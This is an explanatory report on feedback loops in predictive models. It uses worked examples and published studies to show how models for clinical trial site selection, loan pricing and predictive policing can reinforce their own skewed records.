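The Janssen model includes the zeros among its inputs. *FRAMM* (Theodorou, Glass and colleagues, 2024) instead includes them among the outcomes that its model learns to predict. The model is a neural network that ranks sites for both enrolment and racial diversity. Its data came from IQVIA, a large company that runs trials for sponsors, and covered 33,323 sites (in practice, individual investigators) and 4,392 trials from 2016 to 2021.

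For each trial, FRAMM picks a few candidates from a list of fixed length, such as 20. If more than 20 investigators took part in a trial, Theodorou and colleagues listed the 20 who enrolled the most patients. If only 12 took part, they drew eight more at random from the whole pool and recorded each as having enrolled nobody.

Leaving diversity aside, the network's reward in training is the number of patients its picks enrolled minus the number the other candidates enrolled, all divided by the total enrolled. Suppose the 20 candidates enrolled 100 patients and the network's five picks enrolled 50 of them, so the reward is zero. If the network replaces a pick who enrolled ten patients with one of the random eight, who is counted as enrolling none, the reward falls to −0.2, even if the replacement could have enrolled thirty.

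Designers of ranking systems often use random negative examples like these, and many of the zeros are probably close to the truth, since a dermatologist drawn at random for a heart trial would enrol few patients or none. But a zero is misleading when the doctor drawn is a cardiologist whom nobody asked to take part.

FRAMM treats missing inputs much more carefully than missing outcomes. If a site has no claims data, for example, the network uses the other inputs instead of filling in a number. Theodorou and colleagues had a good reason for this, since sites with more minority patients are more likely to have missing data.

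Theodorou and colleagues compared FRAMM with random choice and with Doctor2Vec, an earlier network that predicts enrolment from an investigator's characteristics and patient visits but cannot handle missing data. Each method picked five investigators from 20 and was scored on how far their enrolment fell short of that of the best possible five. With no weight given to diversity, the average shortfall was 62% for random choice, 53% for Doctor2Vec and 51% for FRAMM. The difference between the two networks is within the reported margins of error.

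The test lists had the same invented zeros as the training lists. If a network picked a promising investigator who had never been asked to join a trial, that pick would be scored as a mistake. Part of a good score may therefore come from recognising whom sponsors usually choose.

In *Clinical trial site matching with improved diversity using fair policy learning*, Srinivasa, Qian and colleagues (2022) had already added random investigators to similar IQVIA data and set their enrolment to zero. They tested their model on 480 trials that began after those in the training data, which is closer to how a sponsor would use it. The shortfall was 27% when the model chose ten investigators from 20, and 58% when it chose ten from 100. Choosing from 100 is harder, and a longer list also needs at least as many invented zeros.

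### Two sites with the same capacity

Suppose two sites each enrol 10 patients per trial on average. In their first trials, one by chance enrols 11 and the other 6. The sponsor ranks sites by average past enrolment and has room for only one of the two in each later trial, so it keeps choosing the first site, which enrols 10 each time.

| Trials so far | First site's average | Second site's average | Second site's average if missed trials count as zero |
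|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 10.25 | 6 | 1.5 |

The first site's average moves towards its true value of ten because the sponsor keeps adding trials to its record, while the second site's average stays at six because it gets no new trials. If an analyst records a zero for each trial the second site was not chosen for, its average keeps falling even though it has run no trials since its first.

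The errors that last are therefore underestimates. If the first site had enrolled 15 in its first trial, the sponsor would have used it again and soon learned that 15 was a fluke. A site with an unlucky start doesn't get that second chance. Suppose a sponsor invites back only sites that enrol seven or more patients. If enrolment follows a Poisson distribution, the sponsor would drop, after one trial, about 13% of the sites that average ten. The dropped sites would have a recorded average of about five patients, half their true average.

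Better statistics reduce the error but may not change the decision. *Deep Learning-based Prediction of Clinical Trial Enrollment with Uncertainty Estimates* (Do, Masquelier and colleagues, 2025) assumes a Poisson-gamma process when forecasting how long a trial will take, meaning that each site has its own underlying rate and its enrolment varies randomly around that rate. The best estimate for a site lies between its own record and the average of all sites. If the overall average is ten and is given the same weight as one trial, the estimates after the first trial are 10.5 and 8. This halves the gap between the two sites, but the first still ranks higher and gets the next trial.

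Do and colleagues built a neural network that reads the trial's documents and also gives a range for its forecasts. A sponsor that considered the top of the range might try a little-known site whose range is wide. Alternatively, it could pick a few lower-ranked sites at random, a remedy discussed in the section on measuring what a predictor does to outcomes.

### When being chosen pays for staff

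The second site can still enrol ten patients, and only its record is wrong. But trials bring in money and experience. Suppose each trial funds enough of a research nurse's time to raise a site's capacity by one patient for the next trial, while each missed trial lowers it by one because staff leave. After three more trials, the first site can enrol 13 patients and the second only seven.

The forecast of six was originally too low because of bad luck, but it is now nearly right. If the sponsor tries the second site as a check, the site will enrol about seven patients, which will seem to confirm the ranking. Earlier, when only the record was wrong, one more trial would have exposed the error. Now the site needs several trials, or help with staff, to get back to ten. The sponsor would have to know how many patients the site could enrol with that help, and neither the Janssen model nor FRAMM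 provides this counterfactual prediction.

Some evidence suggests that capacity responds to selection. Yang and colleagues found that most US sites running Alzheimer's trials did better than their peers in other countries. They attributed this to the large number of such trials in the US, which gives sites more experience and leads sponsors to use the best ones in more and more studies. They did not test this explanation.

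Other evidence shows that a poor record can improve with help. Applied Clinical Trials' *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes a cancer trial with 40 sites, several of which had screened nobody for more than a year despite having qualified doctors and access to patients. After six months of tailored plans and clearer instructions, the inactive sites resumed screening. *Closing the Rural-Urban Clinical Trial Divide*, by Thoelke and Knudsen, reports that the number of patients in trials at Altru, a health system in North Dakota and Minnesota, rose by 175% after it joined a partnership that supplies research tools and support. Thoelke works for the company behind those tools, and neither account has a comparison group. The two accounts make it plausible that support changes enrolment, but they don't show how much capacity a site loses when sponsors pass it over.

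### Sites that promise too much

Sponsors have a good reason to rely on sites' past records rather than their forecasts. Hulstaert and colleagues note that sites' answers to feasibility questionnaires often overestimate recruitment, perhaps because investigators have little time and have not seen the full trial plan. Sites also have a reason to be optimistic, because they earn nothing from a trial they don't get.

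Applied Clinical Trials reviewed 14 papers on site selection and found that inaccurate feasibility estimates were the most common concern, raised in nine of them. Sponsors get these estimates by asking the sites how well they will perform, which the article calls circular. It also says that many trials still report 30% to 40% of their sites as non-performing, but that range comes from earlier papers, and the article calls for a consistent definition of "non-performing".

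Estimates of how many trials recruit too slowly also vary widely. Cyprus Mail quotes the consultancy Deloitte as saying about 80% of studies miss their recruitment targets, and lists overestimates by sites among the causes. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 87 trials in which 77% enrolled on schedule, up from 48% in 2012, though the study covered only a few large companies.

When a site promises ten patients and enrols none, the sponsor has paid to open it and has a record of the failure, but a good site that the sponsor skipped leaves no record. A sponsor that learns from the mistakes it can see will keep making its requirements for new sites stricter. This may well reduce the number of non-performing sites, but it also increases the number of good sites the sponsor wrongly skips.

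### Ranking tools in use

Drug companies already use such rankings. Amgen's ATOMIC tool ranks sites on hundreds of factors, including past enrolment. *Follow the Data* (2022), a page Amgen has since updated, reports a 2025 analysis of 13 of the company's studies in which top-ranked sites enrolled patients up to three times faster, on average, than lower-ranked sites.

That suggests the ranking has some value, but the comparison includes only sites that took part. It can't show how the sites Amgen left out would have done, or how much faster a trial runs with ATOMIC than without it. Amgen told Reuters that, at best, the tool could halve an enrolment period of up to 18 months. Amgen also says ATOMIC finds "hidden gems" that nobody had considered. If so, the tool could counteract the loop described above, since claims data can reveal a hospital with many suitable patients and no trial record.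 Amgen does not say how often it picks such sites.

Novartis used AI to choose sites for a 14,000-person trial of its cholesterol drug Leqvio in 2023. Fick and Erman report in *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions* that, according to the company, a process of four to six weeks became a two-hour meeting, and the trial closed with only 13 patients more than its target. Saving time is a benefit, but a shorter process leaves less time to argue for a site that the model ranked low.

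None of these studies followed up on the sites that a model passed over to see how many patients they could have enrolled. The loop is therefore an inference from the models' design and training data.

### Where the trials are

Recent American studies find that trials are concentrated in a few places, that this concentration grew for a time, and that capable doctors elsewhere have no trials. We would expect all three if sponsors keep returning to the same sites.

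*Vulnerability index impacts distribution of prostate cancer clinical trials* (Abreu de Goes, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) maps 884 prostate cancer trials from 2019 to 2025. Only 631 of 3,145 counties had a trial, and 430 of the other 2,514 had a urologist or a relevant cancer specialist. Counties with more prostate cancer did not have more trials. *Success rates of American clinical oncology trials by geographic factors* (Patiyal and Schäffer, 2026) similarly lists ZIP codes that have many oncologists for their population but have never had a cancer trial, though some may have trials in a neighboring ZIP code.

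The number of sites has also fallen. *The Distribution of Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Early Phase Clinical Trial Sites*, by McKelvey, Guidry and colleagues, counted the US sites that opened at least one early-stage, industry-sponsored lung cancer trial each year. The count fell about 44%, from 395 in 2020 to 223 in 2024, while the 20 busiest sites had no major decline. Part of the drop reflects less activity. If each trial is counted once for every site where it opened, the US total fell 31%, from 819 to 566. But the number of sites fell faster, so the average active site opened about 2.5 trials in 2024, up from 2.1 in 2020.

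McKelvey and colleagues suggest a self-reinforcing cycle in which established sites attract more trials, gain expertise and become still more attractive to sponsors. They also point to more complex trials and heavier regulation, which are harder on small sites. Their data can't separate these causes or show that software is responsible. A manager who goes back to the hospitals that performed well last time creates the same pattern without a model. A model trained on that manager's choices may repeat them faster and across more trials.

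The leading community sites in a research network funded by the National Cancer Institute kept opening trials at a fairly steady rate while other small sites declined. This fits the idea that support keeps sites going, but the leading sites may have been stronger to begin with.

### What fast enrolment does for patients

If a drug works, faster enrolment gets it to patients sooner. Faster enrolment also makes a trial less likely to close early and waste its participants' efforts. These benefits can reach people who live far from any site.

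Fast enrolment does not bring trials to places that lack them. Thoelke and Knudsen report that 86% of nonmetropolitan US counties had no cancer trials between 2017 and 2022. *Demographics and Geographic Accessibility of Invasive Fungal Infection Clinical Trial Sites* found that only 7.2% of the rural population lived within 30 miles of a site for any of 21 antifungal treatment trials. Joining a trial does not guarantee better treatment, but for some patients it is the only way to get a new drug before approval.

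Speed also does not make a trial's results apply to people unlike its participants. Theodorou and colleagues cite figures showing that African Americans make up 13.4% of the US population but 5% of trial participants, and Hispanics 18.1% of the population but less than 1% of participants. If a drug works differently in a group, a trial with few members of that group may not detect the difference. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, covered in the section on the law, addresses this problem.

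FRAMM lets a sponsor trade some enrolment for diversity. Its full reward is the enrolment reward plus λ times the entropy of the enrolled population's racial make-up. The sponsor sets λ, and a higher value gives diversity more weight. Entropy measures evenness. With six groups, it runs from 0, when everyone belongs to one group, to about 1.79, when all six are the same size.

FRAMM raised Hispanic enrolment by up to 14%, Black enrolment by up to 27% and Asian enrolment by up to 60% compared with choosing sites for enrolment alone. At the same level of enrolment, it achieved up to 9% more diversity than an existing fair-ranking method. In one multiple sclerosis trial, the sites it chose enrolled more patients than Doctor2Vec's, and the Black share rose from 18% to 26%. Across all the trials, though, more diversity generally meant fewer patients. The calculations assume that the patients who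 enrol at a site have the same racial mix as the site overall. If a hospital in a mixed area enrols mostly white patients, the gains would be smaller.

Srinivasa and colleagues found that selecting for diversity reduced enrolment slightly on average but could reduce it greatly in a single trial. When their model chose ten investigators from 20, adding diversity raised the shortfall in enrolment from 27% to 30%. In a trial of an antibody to prevent COVID-19, the model replaced five sites that had enrolled 413 people in total with five that had enrolled 72. One of the sites it dropped was in a part of Miami that is 87% Hispanic. Entropy is highest when the mix is even, so adding a site that serves mainly one minority group can lower the score.

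The measured loss of enrolment from choosing more diverse sites may also be too high. Theodorou and colleagues explain that the sites with high past enrolment are mostly in white areas because of past inequities, so a sponsor that wants diversity has to choose other sites. But if sponsors seldom asked sites with more minority patients, the data contain little about how well those sites can enrol, and some of them may appear as invented zeros. A sponsor that gave those sites trials and support might lose fewer patients than the model predicts.

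In interviews for *Strategies for enhancing participation of underrepresented patient populations in cancer clinical trials*, sponsors with a good record on diversity described looking beyond the sites they had always used. They now recruit at the satellite clinics of large cancer centres as well as at the main hospital, and they keep US sites open until they reach their US enrolment targets, even though this costs more. Each new clinic that joins a trial also gives the sponsor enrolment data it didn't have before.

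## Credit: when the price of a loan changes the chance of default

A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether they would have repaid, just as a drug company that skips a hospital never learns what would have happened there. The lender's forecasts also affect the interest rate that accepted applicants pay, which can change their chance of default.

### From a forecast to a price or a refusal

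Suppose a lender forecasts that a fraction *d* of borrowers will default, and that defaulters pay back nothing. At interest rate *r* over the life of the loan, each of the others pays back 1 + *r* for every dollar borrowed. If we ignore the lender's own funding and running costs, it breaks even when

(1 − *d*)(1 + *r*) = 1, which gives *r* = *d*/(1 − *d*)

A default forecast of 5% leads to an interest rate of 5.3%, a forecast of 20% to a rate of 25%, and a forecast of 50% to a rate of 100%. The rate rises faster than the forecast because fewer repayers have to cover the losses from more defaulters. Most lenders also cap the rates they charge and refuse applicants whose break-even rate is above the cap.

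A higher rate leaves the borrower with less money each month and more to gain from defaulting. A refused applicant has to go without the money or borrow it elsewhere, often at a higher rate. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) describes a South African lender that normally charged 7.75% to 11.75% a month on four-month loans and refused half of its new applicants. Informal moneylenders in the same country charged 30% to 100% a month. A refused applicant also loses the chance to add a repaid loan to their credit file, the record of past borrowing that lenders use to calculate scores.

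### Two forecasts that would both come true

Take a group of identical borrowers whose risk of default is 0.05 + 0.5*r*. They have a 5% risk on an interest-free loan, and every ten points of interest add five points of risk. These numbers are only for illustration. If the lender charges its break-even rate, a forecast *d* is correct when

*d* = 0.05 + 0.5 × *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d*² − 0.55*d* + 0.05 = 0

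This equation has two solutions. If the lender forecasts that 11.5% of borrowers will default, it charges 13% interest, and 11.5% do default. If it forecasts 43.5%, it charges 77% interest, and 43.5% default. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and performatively stable.

They differ in what happens after a small error. The table follows two lenders that refit their models after every round of loans. One starts slightly below 43.5% and the other slightly above.

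| Round | Forecast (rate charged), starting at 42% | Forecast (rate charged), starting at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0% (72%) | 45.0% (82%) |
| 2 | 41.2% (70%) | 45.9% (85%) |
| 3 | 40.0% (67%) | 47.4% (90%) |
| 4 | 38.4% (62%) | 50.1% (100%) |
| 5 | 36.2% (57%) | 55.2% (123%) |
| 6 | 33.3% (50%) | 66.7% (201%) |

The first lender's forecast keeps falling and reaches 12.2% by the sixteenth round, on its way to 11.5%. The second lender's forecast keeps rising. At a rate of 201% everyone defaults, so no rate lets the lender break even, and it stops lending to the group. The borrowers are the same in both cases, and the starting forecasts are only three percentage points apart.

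The outcome depends on how strongly defaults respond to the forecast. When the forecast is near 11.5%, raising it by one percentage point adds 0.64 points to the default rate, so errors shrink with each refit. Near 43.5%, the same increase adds 1.57 points, so errors grow. The retraining theorem described earlier requires this response to stay below one, which here holds only for forecasts below about 29%.

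A rate ceiling can lead to refusal much sooner. A lender that won't charge more than 36% refuses anyone with a forecast above 26.5%. Without the ceiling, a group whose forecast started at 30% would have ended up at 11.5%. Refusing this group also means the lender forgoes a profit. At 36% interest, 23% of the group would default, and the lender would make $4.72 on every $100 it lent. It would profit at any rate between 13% and 77%. To know this, the lender would need a counterfactual prediction of the default risk at each rate, but its model gives only one number.

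A small change in the borrowers' circumstances can also have a large effect. If their chance of default on an interest-free loan is 8.5%, the lower of the two correct forecasts is 27%, at an interest rate of 37%. If that chance rises to 9%, no forecast is correct and no rate breaks even.

### Credit ratings and the cliff

Manso (2013), in *Feedback effects of credit ratings*, analysed a loop of this kind for companies. Rating agencies grade companies on how likely they are to default, and some loan contracts raise the interest rate when the grade falls. Manso cites a 2002 survey by the agency Moody's in which 87.5% of firms reported having contract terms triggered by a rating. A lower rating also raises interest costs for companies that depend on short-term loans, because they must keep borrowing at rates that reflect their current rating.

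In the model, a company's cash flow varies at random, and its owners choose how low it must fall before they default. A lower rating raises the company's interest, which leads the owners to default sooner. The rating agency wants its ratings to be accurate, so it lowers the rating when it expects earlier default. This feedback can lead to more than one equilibrium. In what Manso calls the soft equilibrium, ratings are high, interest is low and default is rare. In the tough equilibrium, ratings are low, interest is high and default is more common, but the ratings are just as accurate.

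As in the loan example, the starting point determines which equilibrium the process reaches. If the agency starts with the most lenient ratings possible, and the owners and the agency then take turns adjusting to each other, they always reach the soft equilibrium. If it starts with the harshest ratings, they reach the tough one. In one numerical example, expected losses from bankruptcy were close to zero in the soft equilibrium and about 10% of the company's value in the tough one.

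Feedback doesn't always produce two outcomes. If the interest rate is fixed, ratings have no effect on default and there is only one equilibrium. Manso shows that there is also only one when the interest rate depends on the rating, provided that cash flow follows geometric Brownian motion, a standard model in which random percentage changes accumulate with no pull towards a long-run average. The example with the 10% loss used cash flows that have such a pull.

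The agencies knew about the problem. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Standard and Poor's explained why it usually left rating triggers out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Moody's instead began to test whether companies could survive a downgrade. Manso argues that failing this test isn't a good reason for a downgrade, since the company may be safe as long as its rating stays high. Competition between agencies can worsen the problem. If a contract uses the lower of two ratings, only the tough equilibrium is possible, and if it uses the higher one, only the soft equilibrium is. In a sample of 50 loan contracts that Manso cites, 20 used the lower rating and 22 the higher.

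Manso's welfare ranking assumes that ratings don't affect how well the owners run the company. If they do, tough ratings might sometimes be better. Bayona, Peia and Vlahu found in a laboratory experiment that ratings changed investment mainly by changing what investors believed other investors would do. They concluded that inflated ratings probably do more good than harm, because they help investors coordinate on funding a firm.

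*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) cites Manso when using consumer lending as an example of performative prediction. But Manso's paper is a theoretical model of companies whose owners choose when to default, and it does not estimate how a higher interest rate affects someone with a personal loan.

### When a loan lowers the borrower's credit score

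Lending also affects borrowers through their credit scores, which rise when they repay and fall when they default. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, assumed in their simulations that a repayment earns 75 points and a default costs 150. If a borrower repays with probability *p*, the expected change in score is

75*p* − 150(1 − *p*)

This is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying can expect to gain 52.5 points, while one with a 50% chance can expect to lose 37.5.

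A loan usually needs a higher chance of repayment to benefit the lender than to benefit the borrower, because a default costs the lender the sum it lent and a repayment earns it only the interest. The lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment if a default costs four times what a repayment earns, and at 91% if it costs ten times as much. A lender that maximises profit therefore refuses everyone whose score a loan would lower on average, along with some people whose scores it would raise.

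A rule meant to help a disadvantaged group can harm it by making lenders approve too many loans. Suppose 40 people in a group of 100 each have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 60 each have a 50% chance. If the lender approves only the 40, the group gains 2,100 points in total. If the lender has to approve everyone to match its approval rate for a richer group, the other 60 lose 2,250 points. This leaves the group 150 points worse off than if nobody had received a loan, even though 66 of the 100 are expected to repay.

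Liu and colleagues tested such rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Requiring equal approval rates for Black and white applicants lowered the average score of Black applicants when a default cost the lender four times what a repayment earned, but not when it cost ten times what a repayment earned, because the lender was then more cautious. Equalising approval rates only among people who would repay did not lower the average in either case, though Liu and colleagues proved that it can do so in others. They also showed that if a lender underestimates a group's scores, rules that increase lending to that group are more likely to help it.

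This model measures the effect of a loan only by the credit score, but a borrower who used the loan to keep a car, and so a job, might be better off even with a lower score. The model also assumes that refusal does no harm. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extended it by letting refusal lower the score too. If a refusal lowers the score by 50 points, a loan is better for the score than a refusal when the chance of repayment is above 44%. Between 44% and 67%, a borrower can expect to lose points either way, but fewer with the loan.

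They also found that lending to more people in the disadvantaged group can reduce the lender's later losses. Lending to someone just below the break-even point costs the lender little on average. If that person repays, their score rises and they become a profitable customer. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time. In simulations based on the same 2003 credit data, a lender that lowered its cutoff for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580 did better in the next round of lending than one that kept the higher cutoff. Using separate cutoffs by race may be illegal (see the section on the law).

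The result depends on how the lender pursues fairness. When it tried to equalise refusal rates, it also raised the cutoff for white applicants, and the profit it lost on them outweighed the gain. The comparison omits the lender's losses on the extra loans in the first round. These losses are close to zero for applicants near the break-even point but grow as the cutoff falls, so lowering it by 75 points might cost the lender more than it gains.

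In another simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that a default lowers a borrower's score and nothing raises it. Lending to more Black applicants then reduced their average chance of repaying later loans. The lender's decisions still became more accurate, because more of the people it refused in the next round would have defaulted.

### Experiments with interest rates

A lender can't tell from its ordinary records how much the interest rate affects default, since riskier borrowers pay higher rates and would default more often anyway. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if a fixed rule turns a borrower's features into a forecast, the data generally can't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the features. One solution is to set some rates at random.

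Karlan and Zinman did this with the South African lender in 2003. The lender wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records and offered each a random interest rate, from 3.25% a month up to the client's usual rate. Of these, 5,028 applied and 4,348 received loans. In 41% of cases, the borrower learned only after approval that the actual rate would be lower than the one in the letter. This made it possible to compare borrowers who had agreed to the same offer but paid different rates. The comparison separates the effect of the price from the possibility that high offers attract riskier people.

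The lender also told 47% of the clients, chosen at random, that they would keep their low rate on any new loans for a year if they repaid on time. The table shows how both treatments affected three measures of default.

| Measure | Average | Effect of one more point on the monthly rate | Effect of promising cheaper future loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of debt past due | 9% | +0.5 points | −1.9 points |
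| Share of months in arrears | 22% | +0.6 points | −2.8 points |
| Accounts in collection | 12% | +0.1 points | −2.5 points |

The rate had a small effect, which was even marginally distinguishable from zero only for months in arrears. The promise of cheaper future loans had a clearer effect, reducing default by 13% to 21%. This suggests that access to future credit gives people a reason to repay. A borrower who expects the lender to refuse the next application has less to lose by defaulting on the present loan.

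The price effect in the worked example is much stronger than the one Karlan and Zinman estimated. Raising the rate on a four-month loan by one percentage point a month adds at most four points of interest in total, which in the example would raise the risk of default by two points. Karlan and Zinman estimate an increase of between 0.1 and 0.6 points, and their margins of error allow for a little over one.

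Differences between borrowers mattered more than the interest rate. About 15% of the lender's repeat borrowers defaulted, compared with about 30% of first-time borrowers. Even the largest estimate in the table implies that cutting the monthly rate from 11.75% to 3.25% would reduce arrears by about five percentage points. The two comparisons use different measures of default, so they give only a rough idea of how the effects compare in size.

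The price effect may be larger for other loans. These borrowers had all repaid before, and their loans were small. The lender's median loan was 1,000 rand (about $150), or 32% of the borrower's monthly income. The average discount, 3.5 percentage points off the monthly rate, would save such a borrower at most 35 rand a month, about 1% of income. The same discount on a larger or longer loan would matter more to a household's budget.

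Other experiments suggest that a loan's price does affect default. *Forbearance vs. Interest Rates* (Aydın, 2024) studied a lender that offered different kinds of debt relief at random. Cutting the interest rate reduced missed payments the most, even though it lowered borrowers' payments the least. Borrowers also responded to payments due in the future, whether or not they were short of cash at the time. A high rate can therefore lead people to default even if they can afford this month's payment.

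DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis (2021), in *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, used randomized interest rates at a large online lender to estimate how borrowers' demand and the lender's costs change with the rate. They found that lenders' lack of information about borrowers distorts prices a great deal but causes only a small overall loss of welfare. That loss reflects both who accepts a loan at each rate and how they then behave, so it does not isolate the effect of the interest rate on default.

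Whether the loop matters depends on how strongly the interest rate affects default. Karlan and Zinman's largest estimate is 0.6 points of default for up to four points of interest, or about 0.15 points of default per point of interest, compared with 0.5 in the worked example. At 0.15, borrowers with a 5% risk on an interest-free loan would default 5.9% of the time at the break-even rate, and borrowers with a 15% risk would default 18.4% of the time. The loop widens the gap between the two groups from 10 points to 12.5, but most of the gap existed before the lender made any forecast. For the safer group, the forecast would keep rising only if it started above 84%, and a lender with any ordinary rate ceiling would refuse the loan at a much lower forecast.

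## Policing: when patrols decide which crimes are recorded

Unlike a lender, which has no repayment records for applicants it refused, a police department has some records even for districts it seldom patrols, because residents anywhere can phone in a crime. A department that forecasts crime uses its records to decide where to send officers next, and where they go affects which crimes it records.

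### Forecasts about places and people

Place-based systems divide a map into small squares and rank them by how much crime they expect. PredPol, the best known of these systems, borrowed its model from the study of earthquakes. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give this formula for the expected number of crimes per day in a square:

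rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes, of θω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the square's usual rate, estimated from a year of records. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the rate (an "aftershock"), because a burglary makes another one nearby more likely. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers, and ω is how fast the effect fades. Suppose a square usually has 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary doubles the rate to 0.04, and half of that increase is gone after a week. The allocation rule sends officers to the squares with the highest rates, such as the top 20.

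Person-based systems score individuals instead. Chicago's police used an algorithm to produce a "Strategic Subject List" of people rated as at risk of involvement in violence. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* describes Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, who learned of the list when an officer came to his home to warn him against committing further crimes. If such a score counts past arrests, extra police attention can raise it. The European Union prohibits some predictions about individuals, as the section on the law explains.

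Crimes enter police records in two main ways. Residents report some, such as burglaries and car thefts, and officers on patrol discover others, such as drug offences in the street. PredPol's formula treats both as the same kind of event, but only the number of discovered crimes depends directly on where the department sends patrols.

### Patrols that follow their own discoveries

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this process using an urn model from probability theory. One officer covers two districts. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in the first district and a black ball for each in the second. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes in. The chance of patrolling a district is therefore proportional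 to its recorded crime, and each discovery adds to the record. The simplest version leaves out crimes that residents report.

Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to either district, but the record starts with 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer visits the first district about 600 times and finds 60 crimes, and visits the second about 400 times and finds 40. The record is now 120 to 80, still a 60:40 split. The department expected 60% of crime to be in the first district, and 60% of the new crimes were recorded there. The new records would have appeared to confirm any other starting split in the same way.

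Chance finds can shift the split early on, when the urn holds few balls, but later ones hardly change it. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting counts. From a 60:40 start, the first district's share averages 60%. If the urn starts with 60 and 40 balls, that share falls between about 50% and 69% of patrols in 95% of cases. With six and four balls, the range is 30% to 86%. More data make the split steadier but do not move it towards 50:50.

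The result is more extreme if the true rates differ even slightly. Suppose a visit to the first district has an 11% chance of finding a crime and a visit to the second has a 10% chance. Ensign and colleagues think patrols should be allocated in proportion to crime, which would give the first district 52% of them. Instead, its share of patrols tends towards 100%. Patrols there find crime slightly more often, so the district's share of new records is always higher than its share of old ones, and its share of patrols rises with its share of records.

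The theorem gives only the final outcome, which can take a very long time to reach. If each district starts with 50 balls, the first would typically need about 7,000 discoveries to reach a 60% share and more than a trillion to reach 90%. Real systems drop old records, which makes the shift faster. If the department used only the latest year's records, the ratio of the first district's patrols to the second's would grow by 10% a year, giving the first district 72% of patrols after ten years and 90% after 23. If it used only the latest month's records, reaching 90% would take 23 months.

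Sending the officer only to the first district produces 11 discoveries per 100 visits, compared with 10.5 under the proportional split, so a department that judged its patrols by what they found would see no problem. But this allocation harms residents, because one district gets all the stops and searches while the other gets no patrols despite having nearly as much crime.

### Correcting for where officers went

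Crimes that residents report can limit this feedback, because they come in from both districts wherever the officer is. Suppose reports also match the true rates of 11% and 10%. If the department gives reports and discoveries equal weight, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the first district a long-run share of 53.6%, slightly above the correct 52.4%. If discoveries get nine times the weight of reports, the share is 62%. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports can't remove the error entirely, but little of it remains when crime rates are similar and reports are plentiful.

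They also propose a correction for crimes that officers discover on patrol. Each time an officer finds a crime, the department discards the record with a probability equal to that district's share of patrols. In the 60:40 example, officers find 60 crimes in the first district and the department keeps 40% of the records, or 24. Officers find 40 crimes in the second district and the department keeps 60%, also 24. The new records are split evenly, so the total gradually moves towards 50:50. With true rates of 11% and 10%, the department keeps records in the ratio 11 to 10.

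Discarding records is wasteful, leaving the department with only 18 of every 100 discoveries when patrols are split 90:10 between two districts with equal crime. The department could instead keep every record and give it less weight the more often its district is patrolled, as survey statisticians do for groups they have oversampled.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm by filtering its input data. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times. Without the filter, the split of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level. Filtering kept the split around the right level, though it was still noisy.

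The correction depends on officers being equally likely to notice a crime wherever they go. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug use, but people in one use drugs outdoors, so officers notice four times as much of it there. The corrected system would send four-fifths of patrols to that district. The correction also requires some patrols everywhere, because a district that officers never visit produces no discoveries to reweight, and a single discovery in a rarely visited district gets a large weight. Ensign and colleagues add that residents' reports are uneven across areas and types of crime, and that their solution might stop working if reports and discoveries don't track true crime rates.

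### Drug records in Oakland

Drug offences show how much police records can differ from actual behaviour. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. They compared its forecasts with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a simulated population and public health data. According to The Markup's summary (2021), the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. When the simulation added the crimes that extra patrols would discover, the algorithm kept directing patrols to the same places.

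Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their urn model. They compared the Oakland area with the most recorded incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen area that had seven. The first area had 87 times as many recorded incidents but only 1.6 times the estimated drug use (3.69 incidents a day against 2.36). An officer following the records would at first visit the second area about once every 88 days. When the simulation used only crimes that patrols discovered, all patrols ended up in the first area, whereas a split in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 61% there.

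The formula gives the busier area about 66% when it weights reports and discoveries equally. That figure assumes residents report drug use at its true rate, but people seldom phone the police about a neighbour who uses drugs at home, so the version that uses only discoveries is more realistic for this kind of crime.

One objection to the Oakland study was that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), which Lum wrote for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, answers that the study's data were a version of the Oakland police's crime reports, which include those officers file when they discover a drug deal. The study has other limits. No officer patrolled according to its forecasts, and its estimates of drug use reflect where users live, while police may be looking for where people sell drugs. The study shows that the algorithm would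 reproduce a skewed record, but it doesn't show how skewed the records of other crimes are.

### Burglary and car theft in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues tested the PredPol model on burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims often report. The trial ran for 510 days in total across three divisions of the Los Angeles police. For each shift, the algorithm and a crime analyst separately marked 20 squares, each 150 metres across, on a map. A random draw decided which map officers got that day. The officers didn't know there were two kinds of map, and they visited the marked squares when they had time to spare.

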